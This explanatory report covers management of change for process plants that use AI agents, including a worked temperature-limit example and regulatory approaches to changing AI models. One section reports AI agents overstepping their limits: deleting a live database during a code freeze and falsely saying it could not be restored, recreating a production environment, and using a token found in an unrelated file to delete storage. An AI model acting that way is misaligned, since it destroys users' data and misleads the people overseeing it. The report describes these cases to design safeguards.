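Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* notes that the current edition requires changes to an existing safety system to meet the standard. In Britain, HSE's *Discipline guidance* bases the assessment of these changes on clause 17.

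A note to the clause advises companies to review changes to the ordinary control system, other equipment and operating conditions, in case they alter the nature or frequency of demands on the safety system. Raising a temperature limit is such a change, even if nobody modifies the trip.

### A temperature limit, from proposal to close-out

Suppose a reactor has an operating limit of 150 °C, an alarm at 155 °C and a trip at 170 °C. An agent that analyses production data proposes raising the operating limit to 160 °C to increase the yield.

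| Step | What the agent can do | What stays with people | Deciding rule or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Draft the request; search past changes and incidents | An engineer adopts the request | Someone must be able to defend the technical basis |
| Completeness check | Return a form with missing items | Spot checks | Reviewers can still catch a gap that the agent misses |
| Screening | Send a request to a fuller review | Confirm every exemption | An exempted change gets no further review |
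| Assessment | List affected documents; calculate; suggest hazards | Judge the hazards; approve the assessment independently | The assessment needs knowledge of the actual plant |
| Authorisation | Assemble the file | Approve or refuse | OSHA leaves the choice of authoriser to the employer, who answers for it |
| Execution | Prepare the new settings | Modify the trip, if it has to change | IEC 61511 requires qualified personnel |
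| Training and pre-startup review | Draft training material and checklists | Train staff, check that they understand, inspect the plant | Both must be complete before start-up |
| Close-out | Compare settings and documents with the approved request | Resolve differences and sign | The record is the basis for the next review |

The agent's draft contains the yield data and the vessel's design temperature of 200 °C. The agent also checks for completeness and finds that nobody has stated whether the change is permanent. The draft and the finding are useful, and they require little trust in the agent because a reviewer can check them quickly.

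The assessment is harder. At 160 °C the existing alarm would sound continuously, so it would have to move to about 165 °C. If the cooling fails, the reactor heats up by 2 °C a minute. The operator currently has (170 − 155) ÷ 2 = 7.5 minutes between the alarm and the trip, but would have only (170 − 165) ÷ 2 = 2.5 minutes after the change. If it takes five minutes to walk to the standby cooling valve and open it, the operator would not have time to prevent a trip. The plant could then no longer claim a tenfold risk reduction for the operator's response, even though the vessel could easily withstand the new temperature.

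An agent could do this calculation as well as an engineer if it had the five-minute figure. But that figure may not be in any document, and the person most likely to know it is an operator who has made the walk. OSHA requires a team performing a process hazard analysis to include at least one employee with experience of the specific process. The same reasoning applies to MOC assessments, even those the requirement doesn't formally cover.

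To give the operator more time, the team approves a limit of 153 °C with an alarm at 158 °C, which leaves six minutes. It does not raise the trip to 180 °C, because that would modify the safety system and make all of clause 17 apply.

For a safety system, ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* recommends that one competent person or team make the impact assessment and that an independent one approve it. An agent that drafted the request cannot be the independent approver. A second agent might catch some of the first agent's errors, but it could also make the same ones.

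PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), a database company's test of its own design, gives some idea of what a second agent can add. One AI drafts a database change and rehearses it on a copy, another reviews it, and only a conventional program can write to the database. AI models acting alone had broken live database clusters 13 times. The new design blocked 12 of those 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7% of the safe ones. The sample is small, and a reviewer that missed three in ten harmful changes would still block at least 12 of 13 about 6% of the time. The result supports using an AI reviewer as an extra filter, but not as the only reviewer of a change that could injure someone.

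The conventional program is the part of the design that a plant can copy most directly. It could take the approved alarm setting from the signed request, write exactly that value and reject anything else. The agent would then not need write access to the alarm settings.

The company has to update its process safety information, which includes the safe upper and lower temperature limits. It is less clear whether the company must also hold the pre-startup review. OSHA requires it for modified facilities and defines a facility as buildings, containers or equipment, so a company could argue that a new temperature limit modifies none of them. But the alarm setting on the equipment has changed too, and operators who still expect an alarm at 155 °C could misread the situation, so holding the review is safer.

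If the team had approved only a four-week trial, someone would have to restore the old limit afterwards. OSHA warns in its guidance that temporary changes have caused catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless somebody monitors the time limit. An agent is well suited to this monitoring because it can compare the live settings with the approved ones every day and report any that have outlasted their approval.

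### Why screening is the sensitive step

Screening decides whether a request needs a review, though it looks like clerical work. Sending a replacement in kind to review wastes some time, but mislabeling a change as a replacement in kind lets it go ahead without anyone having considered its technical basis or hazards.

Suppose a site handles 1,000 requests a year, of which 100 are real changes. An agent that called everything a replacement in kind would be right 90% of the time. An agent with 99% accuracy would make ten errors, which could mean ten unnecessary reviews or ten unreviewed changes. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the vendor reports the two kinds of error separately. If all ten errors were unreviewed changes, staff who audited a tenth of the exempted requests would find about one of them.

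A missed change also damages later reviews. Say a fitter replaces a gasket rated for 180 °C with one of the same dimensions rated for 150 °C, and the agent classes this as a replacement in kind because the sizes match. No one updates the drawings, so the team that later approves operation at 153 °C will assume the 180 °C gasket is still in place.

Comparing a part with its specification works only if the specification is complete and current. OSHA's standard allows for plants whose original technical information no longer exists. An agent will often produce a confident classification from whatever document it finds, so it needs to show which document it used, and a person needs to check that the document is the right one.

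The safety effects of changes to software and displays are easy to underestimate. ABB gives the example of changing the colours, alarms or graphics on an operator's screen. Staff usually treat such a change as unrelated to safety, but it can slow the operator's response to an alarm and so lower the risk reduction credited to that response. ABB argues that a change that seems harmless still needs an impact assessment, because the purpose of the assessment is to find out whether it is harmless. ABB sells safety systems and has an interest in thorough assessments, but the logic is sound.

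The company can reduce the risk by letting the agent send any request to a fuller review by itself, but requiring a person to confirm each exemption. In the simplest cases, such as when the part number is identical to the one in the current specification, a conventional program could confirm the exemption instead. The program can also send every request that involves a listed alarm, trip or operator display to an assessment, so nobody has to guess the effect first.

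### More proposals than people can assess

An agent can search production data continuously and submit fifty change requests a week. If the reviewers can properly assess only ten a week, the backlog grows by forty requests a week, and after ten weeks it contains forty weeks of work. If they instead review all fifty in the same working hours, a review that used to take four hours has to be done in 48 minutes.

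Software teams already have this problem. Wang and Liu (2026) argue in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* that agents let organisations produce more changes far faster than they can expand their capacity to verify them and accept the remaining risk. They present this as a framework that still needs empirical testing, but whenever teams produce changes faster than they can verify them, unverified changes accumulate.

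One remedy is for reviewers to assess related requests together in a batch, which can improve the review as well as save time. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and reviewers who see each change separately may not consider how any pair interacts. Wang and Liu describe how two agents that rely on different versions of the same facts can each make a correct change and still cause an error in the combined system. But a harmful change is easier to miss in a batch of unrelated ones, and if the plant then malfunctions, staff will not know which change to undo.

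IT departments also use standard changes, which are routine types of change that reviewers assess once and staff may then repeat under set conditions without a new review. A plant might do this for the delay on a minor alarm, allowing steps of up to two seconds. The approval would also need to cap the total, because ten such steps could add twenty seconds. OSHA's rule probably allows this, since it requires people to address the five matters before a change but does not say that they must start afresh each time. The company would have to show that each change stays within what the reviewers considered.

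Risk tiers match the depth of a review to the risk of the change. OSHA's guidance accepts a checklist reviewed by an authorised person for a minor, well-understood change, and suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from operations, maintenance and safety for a complex one. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) similarly provides a log for modifications that need only a preliminary analysis. Somebody still has to choose the tier, so the errors of screening recur in a milder form. An agent rewarded for accepted proposals may also learn to split a large change into several small ones.

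Limiting the number of requests addresses the cause most directly. Wang and Liu call the general idea verification backpressure, meaning that production slows when unverified work accumulates. The company could allow the agent ten open requests and require it to withdraw one before adding an eleventh. Some good ideas would wait, but the agent would have to rank its proposals, which takes little compute. Reports of possible hazards should not count towards the limit.

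Reviewers' attention is another reason for a limit. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, Anthropic gave 1,053 testers of its coding agent a series of permission prompts and replaced one with a plainly dangerous command. Testers stopped it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after fifty or more prompts. These percentages don't apply to an MOC review, which is much slower than a click on a prompt, but a reviewer on the fortieth request of the week also has trouble staying attentive.

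A plant would do best to limit the number of open requests first, because the other remedies fail without that limit. It can then take routine work out of the queue by handling it as standard changes, and use tiers to reserve reviewers' time for changes like the one to the temperature limit.

### Agents that changed live IT systems

In several documented cases, an AI agent made a harmful change to a live IT system without an effective review. None of these cases involved a reactor or an injury.

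In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform. Fortune (2025) reports that during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the users had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. They had not realised that development and live operation shared one database. The agent also wrongly stated that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin then recovered them by hand.

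Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate development and live databases, better restoration and a mode for planning without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these measures but objected that a planning mode still does not enforce a freeze. Under the rules Replit now publishes, the agent cannot modify the live database. Changes to the database's structure take effect when the user publishes the application, after the software has flagged possible data loss and the user has approved the changes. A user who renames a column but doesn't confirm that it is a rename will still lose the data in it.

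Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. The account relied on four people familiar with the matter. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the tool had the same permissions as its operator and that the engineers did not require a second person's approval, although they normally would.

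Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It describes the event as extremely limited, saying that it affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions and that no customers inquired about it. It also rejects the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. Afterwards it introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

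The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action after an engineer has given it too much access. Either a narrower role or a second approver might have prevented the outage. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but a company that gives an agent its operator's permissions also assumes that the agent will be as unlikely as the operator to delete a live system.

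Amazon's online shop had further outages in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays reports of four high-severity incidents in one week and of a promise, in an internal note, of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. By Amazon's account, an agent that only gave advice contributed to an outage because its source was out of date, and an old gasket specification could mislead an agent in the same way.

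An agent can get around a separation that is written down but not enforced, as happened at PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies. Aquino (2026) recounts in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that a coding agent working in a test environment in April 2026 encountered a credential mismatch. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The company lost its production database and the backups, and its founder was still working to restore service thirty hours later.

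These cases show how changes can bypass a review, and the same can happen in a plant. Eleven warnings did not stop an agent that had permission to change the database, and they might not have protected an alarm setting either. A plant also needs to look for forgotten passwords, shared accounts, and test systems still connected to live equipment. The cases don't show that agents cause more failures than people, because nobody has counted the changes that went well.

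A burst vessel cannot be restored the way Lemkin's data was. Changes to a chemical plant are also harder to rehearse, because the plant has only a simulator, while a database company can try a change on an exact copy.

### Whether approval boards reduce failures

Many software engineers would object to adding approvals, and survey evidence supports them. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, analysed several years of surveys of software organisations. It found that approval by an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with a lower share of failed changes. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process, performed better. In 2019, DORA, the research programme behind the book, again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

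A plausible explanation is that board members may know little about the system under review and have little time to assess each change. If they consider forty changes in an hour, each gets ninety seconds. Slow approval also encourages teams to save up changes and release them together, which makes a failure harder to trace.

The survey answers are self-reported, and they cannot establish whether boards slow organisations down or whether organisations with fragile systems set up boards. The research also compares outside approval mainly with peer review and automated testing, so it does not support letting an agent make changes unchecked. After the December outage, Amazon introduced peer review for production access, which is close to the approach the research supports.

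Reversibility matters more for a plant. Suppose a review takes 20 hours of staff time. If one software change in ten fails and each failure takes 10 hours to fix, even a perfect review saves an average of only one hour per change, less than the time it takes. Now suppose one plant change in a thousand would cause an accident as harmful as the loss of a million hours of work. A review that catches only half of these saves an average of 500 hours per change. These invented numbers illustrate how an irreversible loss can justify a review that almost always finds nothing.

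That argument supports review, but not necessarily by a board. OSHA does not require one, and reviewing the temperature request depended on an operator who knew how long it takes to walk to the valve. A committee of senior managers could have approved 160 °C without learning this. A small group that knows the process would be better, with an independent approver for any change that affects a safety system.

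A company that exempts reversible changes from review should not treat a change to a temperature limit as reversible, because restoring the old limit will not cool a reactor that has already lost its cooling.

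## Changes to the AI system itself

An AI agent needs its own change control because its behaviour can change in ways that procedures written for pipes and setpoints easily miss. An example is a maintenance adviser that runs on a language model in a supplier's cloud. It reads vibration measurements and fitters' notes, looks up manuals in a document store, and recommends when to inspect each pump and valve, but a planner decides. The company approved the adviser after testing one combination of model, instructions, documents, tools and plant, and any of these can change afterwards.

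### Where the changes come from

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been considering the same problem in medical devices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency expects such devices to evolve through changes to their models, prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails, and some of those changes will come from a model developer that doesn't make the device. In a plant, the main sources are these:

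| What changes | Who starts it | Can the company see it? | Would ordinary change control catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | The supplier or the company's own data team | Yes if in-house, otherwise only if the supplier reports it | Usually, as a software release |
| New version of a hosted model | The model's developer | Only with a fixed version and advance notice | Often not, since no file on site changes |
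| Edited prompt (the model's standing instructions) | An engineer, a supervisor or the supplier | Yes, if someone keeps a version history | Often not, because it looks like a change of wording |
| New documents in the search store | Anyone who files a document | Yes, but staff may not connect it with the agent | Document control checks the document, but not its effect on the agent |
| New tools or permissions | An IT administrator or the supplier | Yes, in the access records | Usually, though reviewers may consider only security |
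| Changed plant conditions | Plant staff, or nobody | Only through monitoring | MOC catches deliberate changes but may overlook the agent; it misses gradual ones |

A new hosted version is the easiest change to miss. If the adviser's software is set to use "the latest model", the developer can replace the model overnight without anyone at the plant doing anything. Version fixing, or pinning, prevents this. The software is set to use one dated version, which the developer commits not to change before retiring it.

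Documents are a less obvious source of change. Suppose a contractor files the manual for a new type of pump, which needs inspection every twelve months. The adviser finds the manual and starts recommending twelve months for the old pumps too, although they need inspection every six. The manual is correct and went through document control, but nobody checked how it would affect the adviser's recommendations.

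PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft rule for medicine makers from an international body of inspectorates, would require a company to evaluate whether any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process in which it operates calls for a retest of the model, and to fully justify any decision not to retest. For this to work, the company needs a list of what the agent depends on, and the management-of-change (MOC) form for a new pump needs a question about whether the agent reads any data from the pump.

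### Drift

Drift is a change in a system's performance that happens without anyone editing the system. The adviser's inputs may begin to differ from those it was tested on, for example when the pumps run at lower speeds than before. The meaning of an input can also change. After a change of lubricant, a vibration level that used to indicate a worn bearing may be harmless.

Change control needs a trigger, and drift may not provide one. Lenz (2026) makes this point in *Regulating a Moving Target* about the US quality rules for medical devices, under which design changes trigger verification after release. The FDA is considering alternatives that run on a schedule: repeating the original benchmark, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and monitoring for a decline in performance.

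A case from medicine manufacturing shows why someone needs to review outputs in bulk. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool for classifying the risk of production incidents. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A periodic review then found that the tool had rated all of one site's incidents medium or low. The tool had learned from a site that did sterile manufacturing, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated the incident low, or at most medium, and some of those incidents should have been rated high. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

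The tool had not changed, so rerunning its original tests would have revealed nothing. A company therefore needs to monitor both the model, by rerunning a fixed set of test cases, and the plant, by comparing live inputs with the test data.

Counting an AI adviser's mistakes is a slow way to find out whether a change has made it worse. Suppose the plant has 40 dangerous faults a year and the adviser misses 5% of them, or two a year on average. If the miss rate doubles, the average rises to four. But even at the old rate, about one year in seven would have four or more misses by chance, so one such year is weak evidence that the adviser has become less reliable.

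### Why old test results may not carry over

A new version can have a higher average score than the old one and still introduce errors. Suppose the old version gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 965. The new version might have corrected 15 errors and introduced none, or corrected all 50 old errors and introduced 35 new ones. A comparison therefore has to list the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

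New errors can also do more harm than the same number of old ones, because the planners don't yet know where the new version is weak. They may have learned that the old version was weak on pump seals and started checking its advice about them.

The prompt can also cause problems when the model changes, because engineers often write it to correct a particular model's tendencies. If the old version postponed inspections too readily, someone may have added a strongly worded instruction to be cautious. A new version that follows instructions more closely might then recommend early inspection of nearly everything, and planners would start to ignore its recommendations.

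For these reasons, a model developer's own test results can't replace the company's. FDA takes this view of devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's idea of evaluating the final product as configured for use, not just the underlying model.

### Regression testing when outputs vary

In regression testing, engineers rerun cases that an earlier version handled correctly to find out what a change has broken. A conventional deterministic program normally needs only one run per case. The randomness in a language model's answers complicates regression testing in three ways.

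A single run can miss an occasional failure. If the adviser fails a given case one time in twenty, one run has a 95% chance of passing. Engineers need 59 runs of that case to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95).

A rule that the new version must pass every test case is also unworkable. If the version already in use has a 1% chance of failing each of 200 cases, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, so the company would usually reject it too. The company needs to set acceptable failure rates instead, and require zero failures only for the few outputs it could never accept.

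Detecting a small difference in failure rates takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 3% one at the usual 5% significance level, engineers need about 3,800 independent runs of each version. A computer can do that many quickly, but someone has to grade the answers. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recommends using a second language model for most of the grading and validating that model against a sample graded by people. It also reports that FDA would expect the model to be independent, as it would a human grader.

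Tests should also cover the steps an agent takes, including how it responds when a tool returns an error, because it can reach the right answer by an unacceptable route. If the adviser correctly recommends inspecting a pump but never opened the pump's inspection record, it may have guessed. Engineers can also reword a case, change the order of its information or place the case at the end of a long conversation. Innolitics lists all three among the things the FDA wants developers to test.

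Regression testing can show that a new version still handles the known cases about as often as the old one. It shows much less about cases outside the test set, because running the same 200 cases 59 times each doesn't test any new ones. In a passage that Eglovitch quotes, FDA acknowledges that generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual representative testing to be practical.

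### Predetermined change control plans

A company that had to seek new approval for every retraining would seldom retrain. FDA's answer for medical devices is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

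- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, with the performance expected of each. It also states whether software or people will implement them, and whether every device gets the same change.
- The modification protocol is the method: how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
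- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The guidance makes recommendations, but if a manufacturer departs from its authorised plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law.

One of FDA's hypothetical devices is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, stays within a set margin of the original. The retrained model produces significantly fewer false alarms and stays within the margin, so the manufacturer can release it, update the labelling and tell users.

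In the second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The device may well have improved, and the manufacturer would like to advertise the new use, but nobody has reviewed it. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must make a new submission.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer makes it. In FDA's ventilator example, a manufacturer retrains the model as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so the change also requires a new submission.

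The margin in the alarm example is measured from the original device, not from the previous update. If the original sensitivity were 95% and each update only had to come within two points of the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity to 85% without breaking the rule. A plant that writes a similar plan for its adviser should also measure the margin from the original version.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, which found them in 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Most of that period came before the final guidance, so the figure may understate current interest.

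The plans also suit a manufacturer's own retraining better than a new version of another company's language model. FDA wants a small number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify, and a plan to adopt the developer's next release doesn't specify what will change. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. One idea is that model developers could voluntarily give FDA a confidential file about their model, including commitments to announce updates. The comment period closed on 19 October.

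### Fixed models in EU medicines manufacturing

EU regulators initially proposed stricter rules for factories that make medicines. Annex 22 would add AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft released for consultation in July 2025 restricts critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, to models that are both static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input). Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In other applications, qualified staff must take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

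The manufacturer may retrain a static model, but has to put the new version through change control and either retest it or justify not doing so. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer first has to measure how well its staff do the job.

The draft gives little explanation for excluding language models beyond the two properties. Repeatability is useful in testing, because an ordinary regression test then needs only one run per case, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong. A language model can also come close to having both properties if an engineer freezes its parameters, turns off the random choice of words and runs it on fixed hardware and software. The draft would still exclude it by name. A better reason for caution is that free-text inputs are rarely identical, and a slight rewording can change the answer.

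In *Good manufacturing practice*, its page for an expert workshop in June and July 2026, the European Medicines Agency asked whether guardrails can reliably contain invented data and incorrect recommendations, how they can stay effective when the underlying model changes, and how a manufacturer can track a cloud supplier's changes. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient.

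The exclusion may not remain in the final text. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* describes opposition to a categorical ban as one of the consultation's main themes. EMA's Brendan Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafting group would consider shifting the focus from whether a model is deterministic to how it affects the product. As of early November 2026, the 2025 draft was still the current text, and minutes from EMA (2026) give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

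### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has its own test for whether a change to a high-risk system already on the market or in service is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and if it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

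A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with the same user. Whoever makes the modification legally becomes the system's provider and takes on duties such as risk management and technical documentation.

Suppose a gas network operator buys a high-risk system that recommends which valves to close after a leak. If the supplier described quarterly retraining and its limits in the initial assessment, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. The FDA's plans follow a similar logic. If the operator connects the system to the valves so that the system can close them itself, the operator has probably changed the intended purpose and would have to meet the provider's obligations.

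A new version of a hosted model is harder to classify. The system's supplier has to judge whether it planned for the replacement and whether the system still complies, so it needs to know that the model has changed. The maintenance adviser at a chemical plant may fall outside the high-risk rules, but the company still has to make the same judgement for its own safety review.

### A supplier retires the model

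Suppose the adviser runs on a fixed version, and on 1 March the supplier announces that it will switch that version off on 31 August. The company has six months' notice because it negotiated for it. Innolitics advises device makers to agree with their model vendors on both version pinning and notice of changes.

The company opens a change request and gives the new version a full review. Although the new version accepts the same inputs and returns answers in the same format, as a replacement in kind would, only testing can show whether it meets the original specification.

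In March and April, engineers run both versions on 500 past cases, 100 of which contained a dangerous fault. They run each case ten times and count a fault as caught if the adviser flags it in at least nine runs. Before they start, they agree on these thresholds:

- The new version may catch at most two fewer faults than the 95 that the original approved version caught.
- An engineer reviews every fault that the old version caught and the new one misses.
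- Unnecessary inspections may rise by at most 10%.
- The adviser must never recommend postponing a relief-valve test past its due date. A conventional program also blocks any such recommendation.

The new version catches 96 faults, including four that the old version missed, but it misses three that the old version caught. All three are slow seal leaks that were recorded only in the fitters' notes. The total is high enough to pass, but the reviewing engineer doesn't accept this pattern of misses and edits the prompt so that the adviser always reads the notes. Because that edit is also a change, the engineers run all the cases again, and the adviser now catches 98.

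That figure is probably too optimistic, because the engineer wrote the edit with those three leaks in mind. So the team confirms the result on another 100 cases it had set aside. The draft Annex 22 similarly requires that the people who develop a model have no access to its test data, and that the manufacturer record how many times it has used that data.

In May and June both versions run in parallel on live data, but the planners see only the old version's advice. The FDA calls this shadow deployment. The adviser makes 600 recommendations a month, and the versions disagree on 5% of them. Over the two months, engineers examine all 60 disagreements, plus 60 recommendations on which the versions agree, since both can be wrong. The parallel run is a good test of the data connections and everyday advice. It is a poor test of how often the new version misses a dangerous fault, because at 40 faults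 a year only about seven are likely to occur in that time.

The company switches to the new version in early July, which leaves about eight weeks to switch back. FDA asks device makers whether they have criteria for such a rollback. The company has written its own and will roll back if the new version misses one dangerous fault that the old version would have caught, or if the adviser can't read the notes for a week. A rollback restores the old model but doesn't reinstate inspections that planners have already postponed on the new one's advice, so a planner has to review each of those again.

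After 31 August the old version is no longer available, so the plant can only fall back on the fixed inspection calendar it used before it had the adviser. This works only if somebody has kept the calendar up to date and enough planners can still use it.

If the new version had failed its tests, the company could have returned to the calendar or moved to a model on its own server. A local model stays available for as long as the company can run it, and no outside developer can replace it. But the company needs a model whose developer allows local hosting, and it has to maintain the server and test the model as thoroughly as the one it rejected. The documents, the permissions and the plant would still keep changing.

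### The cost of staying on a fixed version

A plant that keeps a fixed version forgoes any improvements in later versions, and models are improving quickly. Suppose the plant has 40 dangerous faults a year, of which the current adviser misses 5% and a new version would miss 3%. If the plant waits six months to test the new version, it would have about 20 faults in that time and miss 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 more of them on average.

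Installing the new version untested also carries a risk. If it has a serious weakness at this plant, misses 30% of faults, and runs for three months before anyone notices, the result is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 additional missed faults. With these figures, six months of testing is worth the delay if the chance of such a weakness is above 0.4 ÷ 2.5, or 16%. If testing takes only one month, the break-even chance falls to about 3%. The company therefore gains more from testing quickly than from keeping one version for years. Never updating would lead to 0.8 additional missed faults every year, and more as later versions improve.

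Innolitics would move most evidence collection to after release, because a trial before release measures only one version and one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to device makers, who would save money this way, but its argument is reasonable where errors become visible quickly and do limited harm. The maintenance adviser is a poor candidate for this approach, because its worst errors may take months to appear and one year of records is too little to reliably detect even a doubling of its miss rate. Lenz observes that FDA has in practice been reluctant to accept less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward.

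Security fixes can't always wait for a month of tests. A model that is kept unchanged remains open to attacks discovered after its release, such as a new form of prompt injection through a contractor's note. Many fixes concern the server, the connectors or the access rights, so the company can install them without replacing the model and then run a short regression test. If the weakness is in the model itself, the company can stop the adviser from reading contractors' notes, or switch the adviser off and plan from the calendar, until the new version has passed its tests.

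## Replacing or reassigning staff when an AI agent is introduced

If the company replaced or reassigned planners when it introduced the AI adviser, too few people may remain who can use the inspection calendar. Changing who does the work can weaken a plant's protection even if the equipment and settings stay the same. Staff check readings, cover for one another and respond to alarms, and some of that work isn't written in any procedure.

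In 1992, fires at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, England, killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel that contained potentially unstable sludge. According to HSE's 2003 information sheet *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, a recent reorganisation had left inexperienced team leaders to organise the cleaning under an overworked area manager. In HSE's experience, companies often examine organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to equipment, because they understand the effects less well and have no generally accepted method of assessment.

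### What the regulators require

The information sheet covers any change to roles, staffing levels or reporting lines that could directly or indirectly affect the control of a major hazard. Companies do not have to follow its advice, but those that do meet their general legal duties. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* lists the sheet as core guidance for major-hazard sites.

British nuclear sites have a stricter rule, Licence Condition 36, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reproduces in its inspection guide *LC 36*, updated in April 2026. The licensee must maintain adequate financial and human resources and "control any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". It must classify each change by its safety significance and document why the change is safe. ONR can order the licensee to halt a change, and the licensee then needs ONR's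 consent to restart it.

Licensees compare each proposal with a nuclear baseline, a record of the posts and skills they need to run the site safely. ONR also warns of "salami slicing", in which a company makes a significant change through a series of minor ones. AI agents make this easy to do by accident. An agent might take over log review in the spring, permit drafting in the autumn and alarm summaries the next year. Each step seems minor, but together they may leave a post with so little visible work that somebody proposes to abolish it.

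In the United States, OSHA's MOC rule does not mention staffing. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum to OSHA's regional administrators, explains that a staffing change needs an MOC review if it leads to a change that the rule does cover, such as one to operating procedures. For example, if a company cuts the number of operators, those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures, so the company has to review the change for both normal running and emergencies. Changes among head-office staff with no operating or maintenance duties do not need a review.

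This leaves a gap, because removing a task that no procedure describes does not change any procedure. A local rule in Contra Costa County, California, is broader. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2024) requires a review before any permanent change to staffing levels in operations, maintenance, health and safety or emergency response, and counts a change that lasts more than 90 days as permanent. A six-month trial without one of these posts would therefore need a review before it began.

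### The second operator's tasks

Suppose two operators run a reactor's control room at night. At the start of each 12-hour shift, the second operator spends 40 minutes reading the past week's logs for problems that develop slowly, such as a pump that three different shifts have had to restart. An agent can now do this in a minute, so the company proposes to move the second operator to day work. This would leave one person in the control room for all 12 hours, although the agent would take over only 40 minutes of the second operator's work.

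HSE recommends mapping, which means listing every task of the people affected, including paperwork and emergency roles, and checking who will do each one afterwards. A job description is a poor starting point because, as Herrmann (2026) explains in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, everyday work depends less on formal rules than on conventions that develop gradually. The assessor therefore needs to talk to both operators and preferably observe a few night shifts.

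| Second operator's task | Written down? | Who does it afterwards | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the logs | Yes | The agent | The company has to test the agent on past logs |
| Watching the screens when the first operator leaves the room | Partly | Nobody | The room is sometimes empty |
| Checking a new setpoint before the first operator enters it | No | Nobody | Only the controller's limits can stop a typing error |
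| Sounding the site alarm and phoning the fire brigade | Yes, in the emergency plan | The first operator | These calls compete with bringing the reactor under control |
| Talking to the first operator in the early hours | No | Nobody | The first operator may become less alert |
| Learning the first operator's job | No | Nobody | The site has no trained successor |

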